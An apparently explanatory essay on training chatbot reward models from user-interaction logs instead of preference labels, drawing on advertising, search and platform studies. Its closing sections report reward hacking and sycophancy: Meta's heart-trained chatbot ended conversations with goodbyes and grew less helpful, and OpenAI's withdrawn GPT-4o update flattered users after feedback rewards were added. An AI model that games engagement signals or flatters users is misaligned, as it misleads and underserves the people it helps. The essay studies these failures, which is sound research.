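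Past comparisons don't show how large b will be in a new field. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) points out that this literature offers no general way to learn how biases are distributed in a new collection of observational studies. The small biases in studies of English schools, for example, are a poor guide to those in studies of drugs or job training, where different people make the choices and the records contain different information. The paper proposes estimating the spread of biases from treatments known to have no effect, since any effect an observational study finds for them must be bias or chance. It then combines that estimate with an experiment. Like the placebo test on 1975 earnings, this works only if the bias for the harmless treatments resembles the bias for the treatment of interest.

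## How estimates from platform logs fared against experiments and expert ratings

Online platforms, like AI companies, keep uniform records of what each user saw and did, whereas surveys, test scores and insurance claims contain little about what people do from day to day. If detailed records can make up for the lack of random assignment, they should do so on platforms. Two large studies at Facebook tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

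### Links that friends shared

Eckles and Bakshy measured how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. A simple comparison would exaggerate the effect, because friends often have the same interests and might share the same link anyway. In the experiment, Facebook randomly chose a small percentage of user–link pairs and hid friends' posts of the link from the user. Users who saw the posts shared the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% when Facebook hid them. Seeing a friend's post therefore made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

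The observational estimate instead used a comparison group of 677 million observations of people who hadn't seen a friend share the link. Without adjustment, seeing a post appeared to make sharing 28.5 times as likely, an overestimate of 320%.

To adjust for this, they estimated each user's propensity to see a friend share a given link and grouped users with similar propensities, a method called propensity stratification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users saw a friend post an article about cycling and 84 of them shared it. Of those who saw the post, 800 were in a high-propensity group, mostly keen cyclists with friends who cycle, and 200 were in a low-propensity group. Among users who saw no such post, 5% of the high-propensity group and 1% of the low-propensity group shared the article. At those rates, the 1,000 users would have shared it about 40 + 2 = 42 times without the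 post, so the post doubled sharing.

An unadjusted comparison gives a different answer because most people who saw no post aren't cyclists. If three-quarters of them are in the low-propensity group, their overall sharing rate is only 2%, and the post seems to have made sharing 4.2 times as likely.

The table shows how the estimate changed as Eckles and Bakshy gave the propensity model more information.

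| Information used in the adjustment | Sharing after seeing a post | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 times as likely | – |
| Age and gender | 22.4 times | 28% |
| Basic information (age, gender, general Facebook activity) | 20.0 times | 39% |
| Basic information and past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 times | 78% |
| Basic information and past sharing from the same website | 8.8 times | 91% |
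| All of the above | 7.4 times | 97% |
| Randomised experiment | 6.8 times | |

Adjusting for age and gender, as researchers commonly do, removed little of the bias. The most useful measure was how often the user had shared links from the same website in the previous six months. It worked much like the pretests in the school studies. Adjusting for thousands of other past behaviours instead removed less of the bias. After adjusting for all of these measures together, the remaining difference from the experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

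This success depended on users having a relevant history. Eckles and Bakshy divided the websites into five groups by how many people had shared links from them before the study. For the least popular fifth, every adjustment left a similarly large bias, because hardly anyone had shared from them before. The overall result looks good largely because a tenth of the websites accounted for more than half of the times someone saw a friend's post.

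### Advertisements

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, made the same kind of comparison for 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into users who could see the ad, typically 90%, and a control group who could not. When the ad won the automatic auction for a space on a control user's page, Facebook showed that user the runner-up instead. Only about 77% of the users who could see the ad did, so the researchers calculated its effect on people who saw it.

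They then ignored the control group to imitate an advertiser who hadn't run an experiment, and compared users who saw the ad with users who could have seen it but didn't. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including age, interests, number of friends, recent clicks on ads and Facebook's prediction of how likely the user was to respond. They also had up to a month of users' earlier actions on the advertiser's website, the kind of history that had worked so well for shared links.

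They tried two methods of adjustment. One was propensity stratification, with 100 groups and a neural network to estimate the propensities. The paper calls it stratified propensity score matching. The other was double machine learning, which adds a model of the outcome. For purchases, this second model predicts each user's chance of buying without the ad. In its standard form, the method estimates the effect per person who saw the ad as

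(1/N) × [ Σ over users who saw it (Y − g) − Σ over users who didn't (e/(1 − e)) × (Y − g) ]

Here N is the number of users who saw the ad, Y is 1 if a user bought the product and 0 if not, g is the predicted chance of buying without the ad, and e is the propensity to see the ad. The weight e/(1 − e) makes the users who didn't see the ad resemble those who did. A user who didn't see it gets a weight of 4 if their propensity was 0.8, and 0.25 if it was 0.2.

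Suppose 1,000 users saw an ad and 50 of them bought the product. If the outcome model predicts that 38 would have bought it anyway, the first sum is 12. Suppose the model also predicts 38 purchases among the weighted users who didn't see the ad, but they made 42. The model's predictions were four too low, so the method subtracts four from the effect. It therefore estimates that the ad caused eight purchases, a lift of 8/42, or 19%.

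With the correction, the estimate is right on average if either model is accurate. Gordon and colleagues trained the models on two-thirds of the users, applied them to the remaining third, and repeated this until they had covered everyone. A model therefore never made predictions about users it had trained on, which guards against errors from memorising the data.

Both methods assume that chance alone decides which of two users with the same recorded information sees the ad. Chance does explain some of the variation, as when one user goes hiking without a phone signal or another stops scrolling just before reaching the ad. But neither method can remove confounding by factors that Facebook didn't record.

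The table gives the median lifts from the version of the paper dated 21 September 2022, which differ from those in other versions.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity stratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding a product to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

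Both methods usually came closer to the experiment than a simple comparison did. Double machine learning reduced the error in about four out of five cases, but it removed at least 80% of the error in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the outcome. In *A comparison of approaches to advertising measurement* (2019), Gordon, Zettelmeyer and two colleagues had already found that observational methods often failed to match the results of 15 Facebook experiments. The later study had much more information about each user, but its errors were still large.

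Besides being exaggerated, the estimates could easily have led an advertiser to pick the worse of two campaigns. Gordon and colleagues sorted the campaigns into ten groups by their experimental lift. For early steps such as page views, the median estimate from double machine learning tended to rise with the true effect. It was 23% in the lowest group, where the ads had done practically nothing, 86% in the fifth group and 281% in the highest. But estimates for individual campaigns varied widely within a group. In the ninth group, where the median experimental lift was 127%, the middle half of the estimates ran from −27% to 930%. For purchases and other final steps, the median estimate did not rise steadily across the lowest eight groups, even though the median experimental lift rose from −1% to 29%.

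The errors tended to be smaller for campaigns seeking new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They also tended to be smaller when more users had not seen the ad, which made the comparison group larger. Even in these cases, the average error remained high.

### Why two studies at one company disagree

Both studies used propensity stratification, so the statistical method doesn't explain their disagreement. A more likely explanation is that they differed in how people came to see what they saw, and in whether Facebook had recorded the reasons.

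Users see a link in a friend's post mainly because of who their friends are and what those friends like. These interests usually change slowly, so six months of sharing history reveals much about them. Users see an ad because it won an auction, which depends on the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality, the competing ads and the predicted chance that the user will respond. Facebook keeps updating that prediction during the campaign.

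Suppose someone starts looking at running shoes online halfway through a shoe company's campaign. Their predicted chance of buying rises, so the ad wins more auctions, and they see it and then buy shoes they would have bought anyway. Gordon and colleagues' data would mostly not capture this change in interest, because they recorded general user characteristics and interests on the Sunday before the campaign, and the predicted response only when the user was first considered in an auction.

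A proper adjustment would need the information behind every auction. Researchers could then estimate the chance that the ad entered the auction, won it, and appeared where the user scrolled far enough to see it. Facebook doesn't normally keep these records. Gordon and colleagues estimate that it runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, so storing everything would be expensive. They conclude that advertisers have "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'", and that better algorithms alone are unlikely to solve it.

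A 2021 working paper by Tunuguntla supports this diagnosis. As Gordon and colleagues describe it, Tunuguntla built a system for buying online ads and kept detailed records of each opportunity to bid. The study estimated the effect of the bid, rather than of seeing the ad, by predicting what would have happened if the bid had been zero. This avoids much of the problem because the system chooses the bid by a known rule, while whether a user sees the ad also depends on competitors and on the user. The estimate closely matched that of a randomised experiment. Gordon and colleagues want the method tested on more campaigns and more sophisticated platforms before they rely on it.

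The size of the effects also matters, because a given error distorts small effects more. In the study of shared links, the best adjustment estimated that 0.0175% of users would have shared a link without seeing a friend's post, about 9% below the true figure of 0.0192%. That error hardly mattered because seeing the post made sharing almost seven times as likely. The same error for an ad with a true lift of 5% would give an estimated lift of 15%. By a rough calculation from the medians, double machine learning underestimated what users would have done without the ads by 15% to 30%. Its predictions were therefore worse than the best ones for shared links, but by less than the headline results suggest.

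### What a click on a search result means

Training a search engine on clicks resembles training a reward model on an interaction log, and search researchers have compared clicks with deliberate judgments for more than twenty years.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eye movements as they used Google to answer ten set questions. Judges later ranked the same search results by how promising they looked. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked on the top one much more often. They may have done so because the top result was better, so the researchers secretly swapped the top two for some students.

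Some students clicked on only one of the top two results, on either normal or swapped pages. When the judges preferred the top result, 34 of these students' 36 clicks went to it. When the judges preferred the second result, 15 of 24 clicks still went to the top one. The students apparently trusted Google's order even when it was wrong.

Clicks also depended on what else was on the page. When the researchers reversed the whole list, so that the worst results came first, the students clicked on results that the judges ranked lower. A click therefore shows only that a result looked better than the alternatives someone had noticed.

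Joachims and colleagues got more reliable information by comparing results on the same page. If a student clicked on the third result but not the second, the researchers inferred that the student preferred the third. People mostly read from the top down, so the student had probably seen the second result and rejected it. On normal pages, these inferred preferences agreed with a judge's 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The rule worked about as well on swapped and reversed pages. It also worked when judges read the web pages themselves instead of the short descriptions, with 78.2% agreement compared with 86.4% between judges.

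Preferences inferred from a log can look accurate merely because the existing product is already good. Another rule was that a student preferred the clicked result to the one just below it. It was right 84.1% of the time in the main study, where students saw Google's usual order, but only 70.0% of the time when the order was reversed. It would have been right 62.4% of the time even if students had always clicked the top result without reading anything, because Google usually puts better results higher.

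The study was small, with usable eye-tracking data from 29 students in the main part and 16 in the part with altered pages. A follow-up, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, found that such comparisons also work across a series of rephrased searches. This finding is encouraging for rephrased chatbot requests, but it relies on which results people clicked, and a rephrased request alone reveals much less. Like a preference label, the successful rule compares two options the same person saw while trying to answer the same question.

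### Baidu's clicks and its expert ratings

Agreement on single pairs doesn't guarantee that a model trained on clicks will rank results well. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, using data from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. The full log covers 1.2 billion searches, and experts had rated the results for about 7,000 queries on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers trained models on clicks, with and without statistical correction, and checked how well the models ranked the expert-rated results.

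The corrections deal with the fact that people look less often at results further down the page. They assume that

P(click) = P(user looks at this position) × P(result is relevant)

ImplicitRM multiplies two probabilities in the same way. RegressionEM, one of the methods in the Baidu study, handles unclicked results with the same formula that ImplicitRM uses for uncopied answers.

Search engines have an important advantage because their logs record each result's position, and the same result sometimes appears in different positions for the same query. If people click on it twice as often in first place as in third, its position probably explains the difference. Four ways of estimating the effect of position gave similar answers for Baidu, so Hager and colleagues doubt that what followed happened because many explanations fit the same log.

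The corrections made the models better at predicting clicks but not consistently better at ranking. The researchers scored each ranking by adding up the ratings of its top ten results, with more weight on those near the top. In one set of tests, models that learned from each result separately scored 7.55 without correction and between 7.44 and 7.66 with it. Training the model to compare results with one another, still without correction, raised the score to 8.23. When the researchers trained whole language models on the clicks, the best one scored 8.48 without correction, while two corrected versions of it scored 7.45 and 7.80.

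All the models trained on clicks did worse than BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query, with more weight on rare words. BM25 scored 9.54 without learning anything from users. Even when the researchers gave their models the BM25 score as an input, the best one scored 7.81.

de Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, added a model trained on the expert ratings themselves and tested it on ratings held back from its training. It scored 10.95. Their best click-trained model scored 7.62, although it had about ten times as many training examples.

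| How the results were ranked | Score against expert ratings |
|---|---|
| Random order | 6.69 |
| Trained on clicks, each result separately, no correction | 7.55 |
| The same, with RegressionEM | 7.66 |
| Trained on clicks by comparing results, no correction | 8.23 |
| Best language model trained on clicks, no correction | 8.48 |
| BM25 | 9.54 |
| Trained on expert ratings (de Haan and Hager) | 10.95 |

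The test favoured deliberate judgments, so their win is less decisive than it looks. The same experts provided the ratings for training and testing, and both sets covered the same kinds of queries and documents. Users might want something different from what the experts valued. The model trained on ratings also used a different algorithm from the click-trained models, and Hager and colleagues had shown that the choice of training method could change the score considerably.

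The test documents also differed from those in the log. Users had seen only the top ten results, which Baidu had already selected as relevant. Experts rated documents from the top 1,000 candidates, including many that no user would have seen. A model trained on clicks learns to choose between fairly good results but gets few examples of really bad ones. BM25 may do well because it gives low scores to documents that don't mention the subject of the query.

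De Haan and Hager also trained a model to imitate Baidu's own ranking system. It closely reproduced the order of results in the log, but scored only 7.33 on the expert-rated documents, not far above random order. Baidu's real system is presumably much better, so models trained on logged results probably perform poorly on the wider range of documents in the test.

### Later work on clicks

*RewardRank* (2025) used a method especially close to how developers train chatbots. The researchers trained a reward model on logs to predict how users respond to a whole list of results, then trained a ranking model to maximise the predicted response. In a simulation of Baidu's users, 53.6% of the resulting lists received at least one click, compared with 52.4% for a standard method and 55.3% for the best possible order. With real clicks, the method scored 8.42 against Baidu's expert ratings, slightly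 above the 8.23 for the click-trained model that compared results but well below BM25.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out when correcting for position can succeed. They studied two-tower models, which predict clicks by adding a score from one network for the result to a score from another for its position. The search engine then ranks results by the first score alone. If every result always appears in the same position, a developer could add one point to the score for first place and subtract one from every result shown there. The predicted clicks would stay the same, but the ranking could change. If a result appears in both first and second place, its own score must be the same in both, so any change to one position's score has to be matched in the other, which fixes the comparison between results shown in those positions. Showing similar results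 in different positions can also do this, but only approximately.

The existing ranking can cause trouble even when this condition holds. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke found that it causes no bias if the model describes users' behaviour exactly. If the model is wrong, a ranking that already puts good results first can magnify the errors. For example, a model might allow for where people look but not for the extra trust they place in the top result. Improving a search engine could then make its new logs worse for training. De Haan and Hager found no sign of this at Baidu, where two corrections for the problem slightly lowered the score.

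In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared clicks with relevance labels written by a language model. On data from Baidu and another Chinese search engine, models trained on clicks did better for common queries, while models trained on the labels did better for less common ones. Most results for a common query are relevant, and clicks help show which of them people find trustworthy or well made. The language model was better at judging whether a document matched the query, which matters more when there are few clicks to learn from.

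The models trained on clicks were also worse at telling relevant documents from irrelevant ones. They improved when Yu and colleagues added clearly irrelevant documents to the training data. This suggests that the narrow range of documents in the log explains at least part of the poor results at Baidu. Training on both clicks and labels improved ranking for both common and rare queries.

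## What the record predicts for reward models learned from logs

No one appears to have published a within-study comparison on chatbot logs, so any forecast has to rely on studies from job training, medicine, advertising and search. The main parts of those studies have rough counterparts in a chatbot.

| | Job training | Facebook ads | Chatbot log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A training course | Seeing an ad | An answer |
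| Outcome | Later earnings | A purchase | A reaction, such as a heart or a complaint |
| What decides who gets the treatment | People's choices and circumstances | An auction | A random draw, given the conversation |
| What a blank in the record means | Earnings unknown | No purchase | Almost anything |

The important differences are in the last two rows. When a shopper doesn't buy the shoes, the log records the outcome itself, but a chatbot user who leaves no heart may still have loved the answer. Selection therefore affects both who reacts in a chatbot log and which conversations continue. People who get a bad first answer may leave, in which case later turns come mostly from users who were satisfied or stubborn enough to stay.

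### The random draw behind each answer

A chatbot writes an answer one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text it has received so far, then normally draws one at random. Two users who send identical text can get different answers, and nothing about the users explains the difference, because the chatbot has only the text to go on:

P(answer | conversation, user) = P(answer | conversation)

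Ads on Facebook don't meet this condition, since the auctions used information about users that nobody stored.

Suppose 10,000 people open a conversation with the same question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets. The chatbot has no access to their past conversations and gives the careful answer 70% of the time. About 7,000 people get the careful answer and 3,000 the brief one, and apart from chance, nurses make up the same share of both groups. The difference in how often the two groups thank the chatbot is then the result of a randomised experiment that nobody had to set up. In the earlier example with nurses and patients, the brief answer looked better only because the chatbot had used past conversations to identify the nurses. If the log stores those conversations as part of the text the chatbot received, the developer can again make a fair comparison, between people for whom that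 text was the same.

The developer can also calculate the propensity of each answer exactly, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers studying job training had to estimate propensities from a few facts about each person. Gordon and colleagues suggest that advertisers look for randomness already present in ad systems, such as rules that leave an advertiser out of some auctions so that its budget lasts longer. A chatbot has such randomness in nearly every answer. That is a good reason to expect less confounding in chatbot logs than in advertising data, though it is an inference from how chatbots work.

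### Where the randomness stops helping

Hardly any two conversations are identical. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that often only one person judges a given prompt and answer. A reward model therefore has to compare answers across conversations with different people. In principle the text contains everything that influenced the answer, but the reward model sees only one reaction per conversation and has to estimate how much of it came from the person and the question. In the earlier example of medical experts, a model that underestimates the effect of their questions would attribute their reactions to the jargon in the answers. A larger log should reduce this error, but it wouldn't help with a trait that influenced the answer without appearing in the text.

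Such traits can matter when a company routes users to different models. If paying customers get a stronger model and also complain more readily, the stronger model's answers will look worse than they are unless the log records who was paying. Pooling several months of logs creates a similar problem if both the model and its users changed over that period. A developer who sets the chatbot to always pick the most likely token removes the randomness in its answers.

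The log also contains no reactions to answers that the chatbot never gives, which is why *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) calls logged feedback "partial". If the chatbot refuses every request for a poison recipe, no amount of logged data will show how users would have reacted to the recipe.

When the old and new models give the same answers with different probabilities, a developer can weight each logged reaction by the new probability divided by the old one. This method quickly becomes unreliable as answers get longer. If the new model makes each token of a 200-token answer 1% more likely, the weight is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7. At 10% per token, the weight is about 190 million, and one user's reaction could outweigh all the others. In practice, the developer has to group answers by features such as length or tone and hope that these features cover what users care about.

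Even perfect randomisation doesn't fill in missing reactions. Suppose 60% of readers like an answer written as a paragraph and 50% like the same answer as a table. If only satisfied readers copy the answer, and 10% of them copy the paragraph while 20% copy the table, the overall copy rates are 6% and 10%. An experiment would correctly find that the table causes more copying, but a developer who treated copying as a measure of satisfaction would choose the version that fewer readers liked. Dropping the users who didn't react can make the comparison even less reliable, because the answer influences who reacts and the remaining users in the two groups may no longer be alike.

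### Predictions that could fail

The following predictions are inferences from other fields, and nobody has yet tested them on chatbots.

Corrections should work best for users with a long record of the same kind of reaction. Adjusting for past shares from the same website removed most of the bias in the Facebook study of shared links, and adjusting for earlier test scores had a similar effect in schools. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is how often a user has copied answers to similar questions. A user who copies almost every recipe but not this one probably disliked it, but we can infer very little from a missing copy if the user has never copied anything. The prediction is wrong if corrected scores are as accurate for newcomers as for regular users.

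By the same reasoning, corrections should do worse on new behaviour, for example just after a company adds a button or a voice mode. Eckles and Bakshy warn about both new and rare behaviours, but the evidence on rarity is mixed. In the advertising experiments, Gordon and colleagues found smaller percentage errors when fewer people in the control group bought the product. They think this is because there are then fewer purchases that would have happened without the ad and could be mistaken for its effect. A developer who compares two answers doesn't get this benefit, because different kinds of users can leave reactions to either answer.

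Rare reactions are also noisy. A developer would need about 1.6 million examples of each kind of answer to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hearts from 0.10% to 0.11%. Detecting that people choose one kind over the other 55% of the time takes about 800 preference labels.

Safety is likely to be the hardest case. Few users have a relevant history, the chatbot rarely gives the answers that a developer would want to compare with a refusal, and some users want the harmful answer. Others may not recognise a good answer. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) concerns chatbots' advice for people whose abusers use technology against them, for instance to track them. Experts judged 22 of the answers perfect, but participants didn't rate these significantly differently from the rest, either on their confidence in the answers or on how hard the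 answers were to follow. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a real difference. The researchers requested these ratings, so the result counts against labels from laypeople as much as against logs.

A reward model learned from logs should make large errors on particular subjects even when it is accurate on average. Meta's log-derived reward model predicted changes in hearts across ten chatbot versions with a correlation of 0.95, but it could have overestimated an improvement in coding and underestimated one in health advice by the same amount. Meta could check by comparing predicted and actual changes for each subject. If the errors were small on every subject, this expectation would be wrong.

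Finally, recording how each answer came about should help more than a better statistical method. The record would include the full text the chatbot received (with any hidden instructions and stored memories), the model version, the routing rule and the token probabilities. To test this, a developer could compare an elaborate method applied to half of these records with a simple method applied to all of them. The prediction applies mainly to confounding, because developers can't tell from routing records whether a silent user was satisfied.

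### Mouse movements and labels for the same answers

The closest thing to a direct check is IFLLM, a dataset from Chang and colleagues that contains both behaviour and preference labels for the same people and answers. After quality checks, it covers 1,336 question-and-answer sessions with 59 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers picked topics they wanted to learn about and questioned either one chatbot or two side by side. The website chose the chatbots at random from four, so the workers' traits couldn't influence which ones they got. The website also recorded the workers' mouse and eye positions about ten times a second.

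A reward model given only the text predicted the worker's choice in 55% of 695 side-by-side comparisons, barely better than guessing. A model that used behaviour and text lengths reached 64%. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. Without this selection, accuracy was 60.7%. Removing unhelpful features can legitimately improve a model, so the true accuracy may lie between the figures with and without selection.

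They then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the results out of ten.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy at predicting labels | Gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The workers' own labels | – | 0.11 |
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Eye movements | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse movements | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and eye movements | 64.2% | 0.19 |

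Training on preferences predicted from mouse data produced about three times the gain of training on the labels themselves. The comparison is flawed, however, because the training method gave more weight to confident predictions, and the labels came without any measure of confidence. Chang and colleagues attribute the labels' poor result to this difference. Oddly, adding eye movements improved the predictions but nearly halved the gain. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, since the standard errors were about 0.05. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted to noise in the eye-tracking data.

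More fundamentally, the behaviour model used the workers' labels to learn what mouse movements mean. IFLLM therefore shows that behaviour can add information to labels, and perhaps make a small number of them more useful, but not that a developer could do without them. The workers also knew they had to judge every answer before asking another question, so they may have read more carefully than someone who just wants an answer.

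An ordinary log records one answer at a time, and the results in that setting were much weaker. When Chang and colleagues tried to predict a worker's rating of a single answer from behaviour, R² was only about 0.05. Their reward model also needs a reader's mouse movements as input, so it can't score an answer that nobody has read.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used both kinds of reward model to train the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some learned from annotators' preference labels, and others learned to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a reply within ten minutes. Meta used the labels for the main reward because the reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The A/B tests compared successive versions of the whole chatbot, so they can't show how well either source would have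 done alone.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would need to train both reward models on the same users and answers, then compare them on an outcome that neither had learned to predict. For a random sample of messages, the chatbot could draw two answers, show the user one at random, and log the reaction. Once these users had moved on, the product would ask a random tenth of them to compare the answer they saw with the one it had held back, so that the same people supplied both reactions and judgments.

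Choosing at random whom to ask would also show whether the request changes how people behave afterwards. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied. Many users would ignore the request, so the labels would have selection bias too. The company could pay annotators to judge the pairs that users skipped, but the annotators would know less about what those users needed.

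Some users would click without reading. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to spot them by showing answers from a stronger and a weaker model side by side. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users might choose either equally often. The test could include some such pairs.

It should also repeat some of the comparisons. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made the same choice again only 68% of the time. Suppose each choice matches the person's settled preference with probability a, and errors are independent. Two choices on the same comparison then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.68 when a is 0.8. Even a perfect reward model would agree with such labels only 80% of the time, so a score of 75% would be excellent.

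The company would train three reward models from the same base model: one on the raw reactions, one on the statistically corrected reactions, and one on the labels. It should compare them once with equal numbers of answers and once with equal budgets, since logs are attractive mainly because they are cheap and plentiful.

To score the reward models, the company would randomly assign new users to four groups. For each message, the chatbot would write eight answers. In three groups, one of the reward models would pick the answer to show, and in the fourth, the answer would be picked at random. Hearts would favour the model trained on reactions, and new side-by-side choices would favour the one trained on labels, so neither would be a good measure of success. Ratings would also be flawed. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), users' ratings were only weakly related to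 the feelings they expressed in interviews.

An AI judge would be cheap, but it might miss improvements that come from user feedback. In a further test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a language model picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it needed the user's complaint to fix it.

Better measures would be whether the user's code ran, whether they had to repeat the question, and whether they said a week later that the answer had worked. Experts would check health and safety answers. The company could also count how many users return, but Han and colleagues warn that such long-term behaviour is much harder to predict from individual answers.

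If about 60% of users say that an answer worked, detecting a difference of one percentage point between two groups takes about 38,000 users in each. Checking ten subject areas separately would take 380,000 users per group. Few universities could recruit that many people, but a company with tens of millions of users could.

If people served by the log-derived models did as well as the others in every subject, developers would have good evidence that logs can replace labels for choosing between answers. If those people did well with coding but badly with health advice, developers would know where to spend money on labels. Training a chatbot on the scores would still be a harder test, because errors in the scores do more harm there than in picking from eight ordinary answers.

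## What happens when a model is trained on user reactions

A score that ranks finished chatbots well may still fail as a training target, because those chatbots haven't learned to exploit its mistakes. Meta's experiment with hearts shows what can happen when a developer trains a chatbot to raise a score that predicts user reactions.

### Training Meta's chatbot for hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. If a new user's rate of giving hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-up.

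Because hearts are rare, the researchers built a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had one. Their reward model took up to ten turns of conversation and the chatbot's reply as input. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the reply with the heart higher 85% of the time. Its average score also correlated at 0.95 with heart rates in A/B tests, but Meta hadn't trained any of the ten versions compared to raise the score.

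The researchers then trained three new versions on a weighted mix of reward models. The helpfulness and safety models, both trained on annotators' preference labels, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The model that predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
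|---|---|---|---|
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The method worked as a way to collect hearts, and the score still predicted them fairly well after training. The score rose by 18% and 33%, both within the margins of error for the actual increases in hearts (about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%). The comparison is rough because the extra hearts in the training data inflated the scores.

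It also made the answers less helpful. Han and colleagues report losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because helpfulness scores have no natural zero. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. The real loss may be larger, since training was also pushing the helpfulness score up.

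The researchers read samples of the replies and found them more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. On that evidence, hearts can't replace labels where accuracy matters.

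### Why the chatbot learned to say goodbye

With the higher weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason. It repeatedly said goodbye to one user who kept sending gibberish. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often give a heart as they leave.

This is confounding, because hearts and goodbyes are both more common at the end of a conversation. The table shows an invented log of ten million replies in which saying goodbye has no effect on whether a reply gets a heart.

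| Replies that received a heart | With "bye" | Without "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation ending | 125 of 50,000 (0.25%) | 1,125 of 450,000 (0.25%) |
| Conversation continuing | 19 of 19,000 (0.10%) | 9,481 of 9,481,000 (0.10%) |
| All replies | 144 of 69,000 (0.21%) | 10,606 of 9,931,000 (0.11%) |

Replies with "bye" receive hearts about twice as often overall, although the word makes no difference at either stage of a conversation. A chatbot trained on this pattern will say goodbye to people who have just arrived. The reward model could in principle detect from the earlier messages whether a conversation is ending, but "bye" in the reply is an easier signal.

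Some goodbyes may lead users to give hearts, because a warm farewell invites a friendly response. The A/B test can't show whether they do, since the chatbot's tone changed at the same time. Meta also counted hearts per prompt, so the rate can rise just because conversations get shorter. Suppose 1,000 conversations of ten prompts each produce ten hearts, a rate of 0.1%. If the chatbot cuts the conversations to eight prompts each and users still give ten hearts, the rate rises by 25% although nobody is any happier. Counting hearts per user would avoid this problem.

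Nie and colleagues found a similar bias in the thumbs-up that people gave Meta's AI characters. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. They also tended to react to the final answer rather than to clarifying questions, so models that predicted thumbs-up favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. The heart-trained chatbots likewise ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

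Having labels on single answers instead of comparisons doesn't seem to be the main problem. In a separate test, Han and colleagues randomly dropped one answer from each pair that annotators had compared, then trained a reward model on the remaining answers, each marked good or bad. This model was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. But the marks came from annotators' comparisons, so they didn't depend on whether a user was about to leave.

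The correlation of 0.95 therefore shows that one measure of hearts predicts another, not that hearts measure how much users benefit. The link between hearts and returning users is observational, and people who already like a chatbot may give more hearts and return more often. Han and colleagues report how many extra hearts the trained versions received, but not whether their users returned more often.

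### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. The next day, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

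OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but believes that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the problem.

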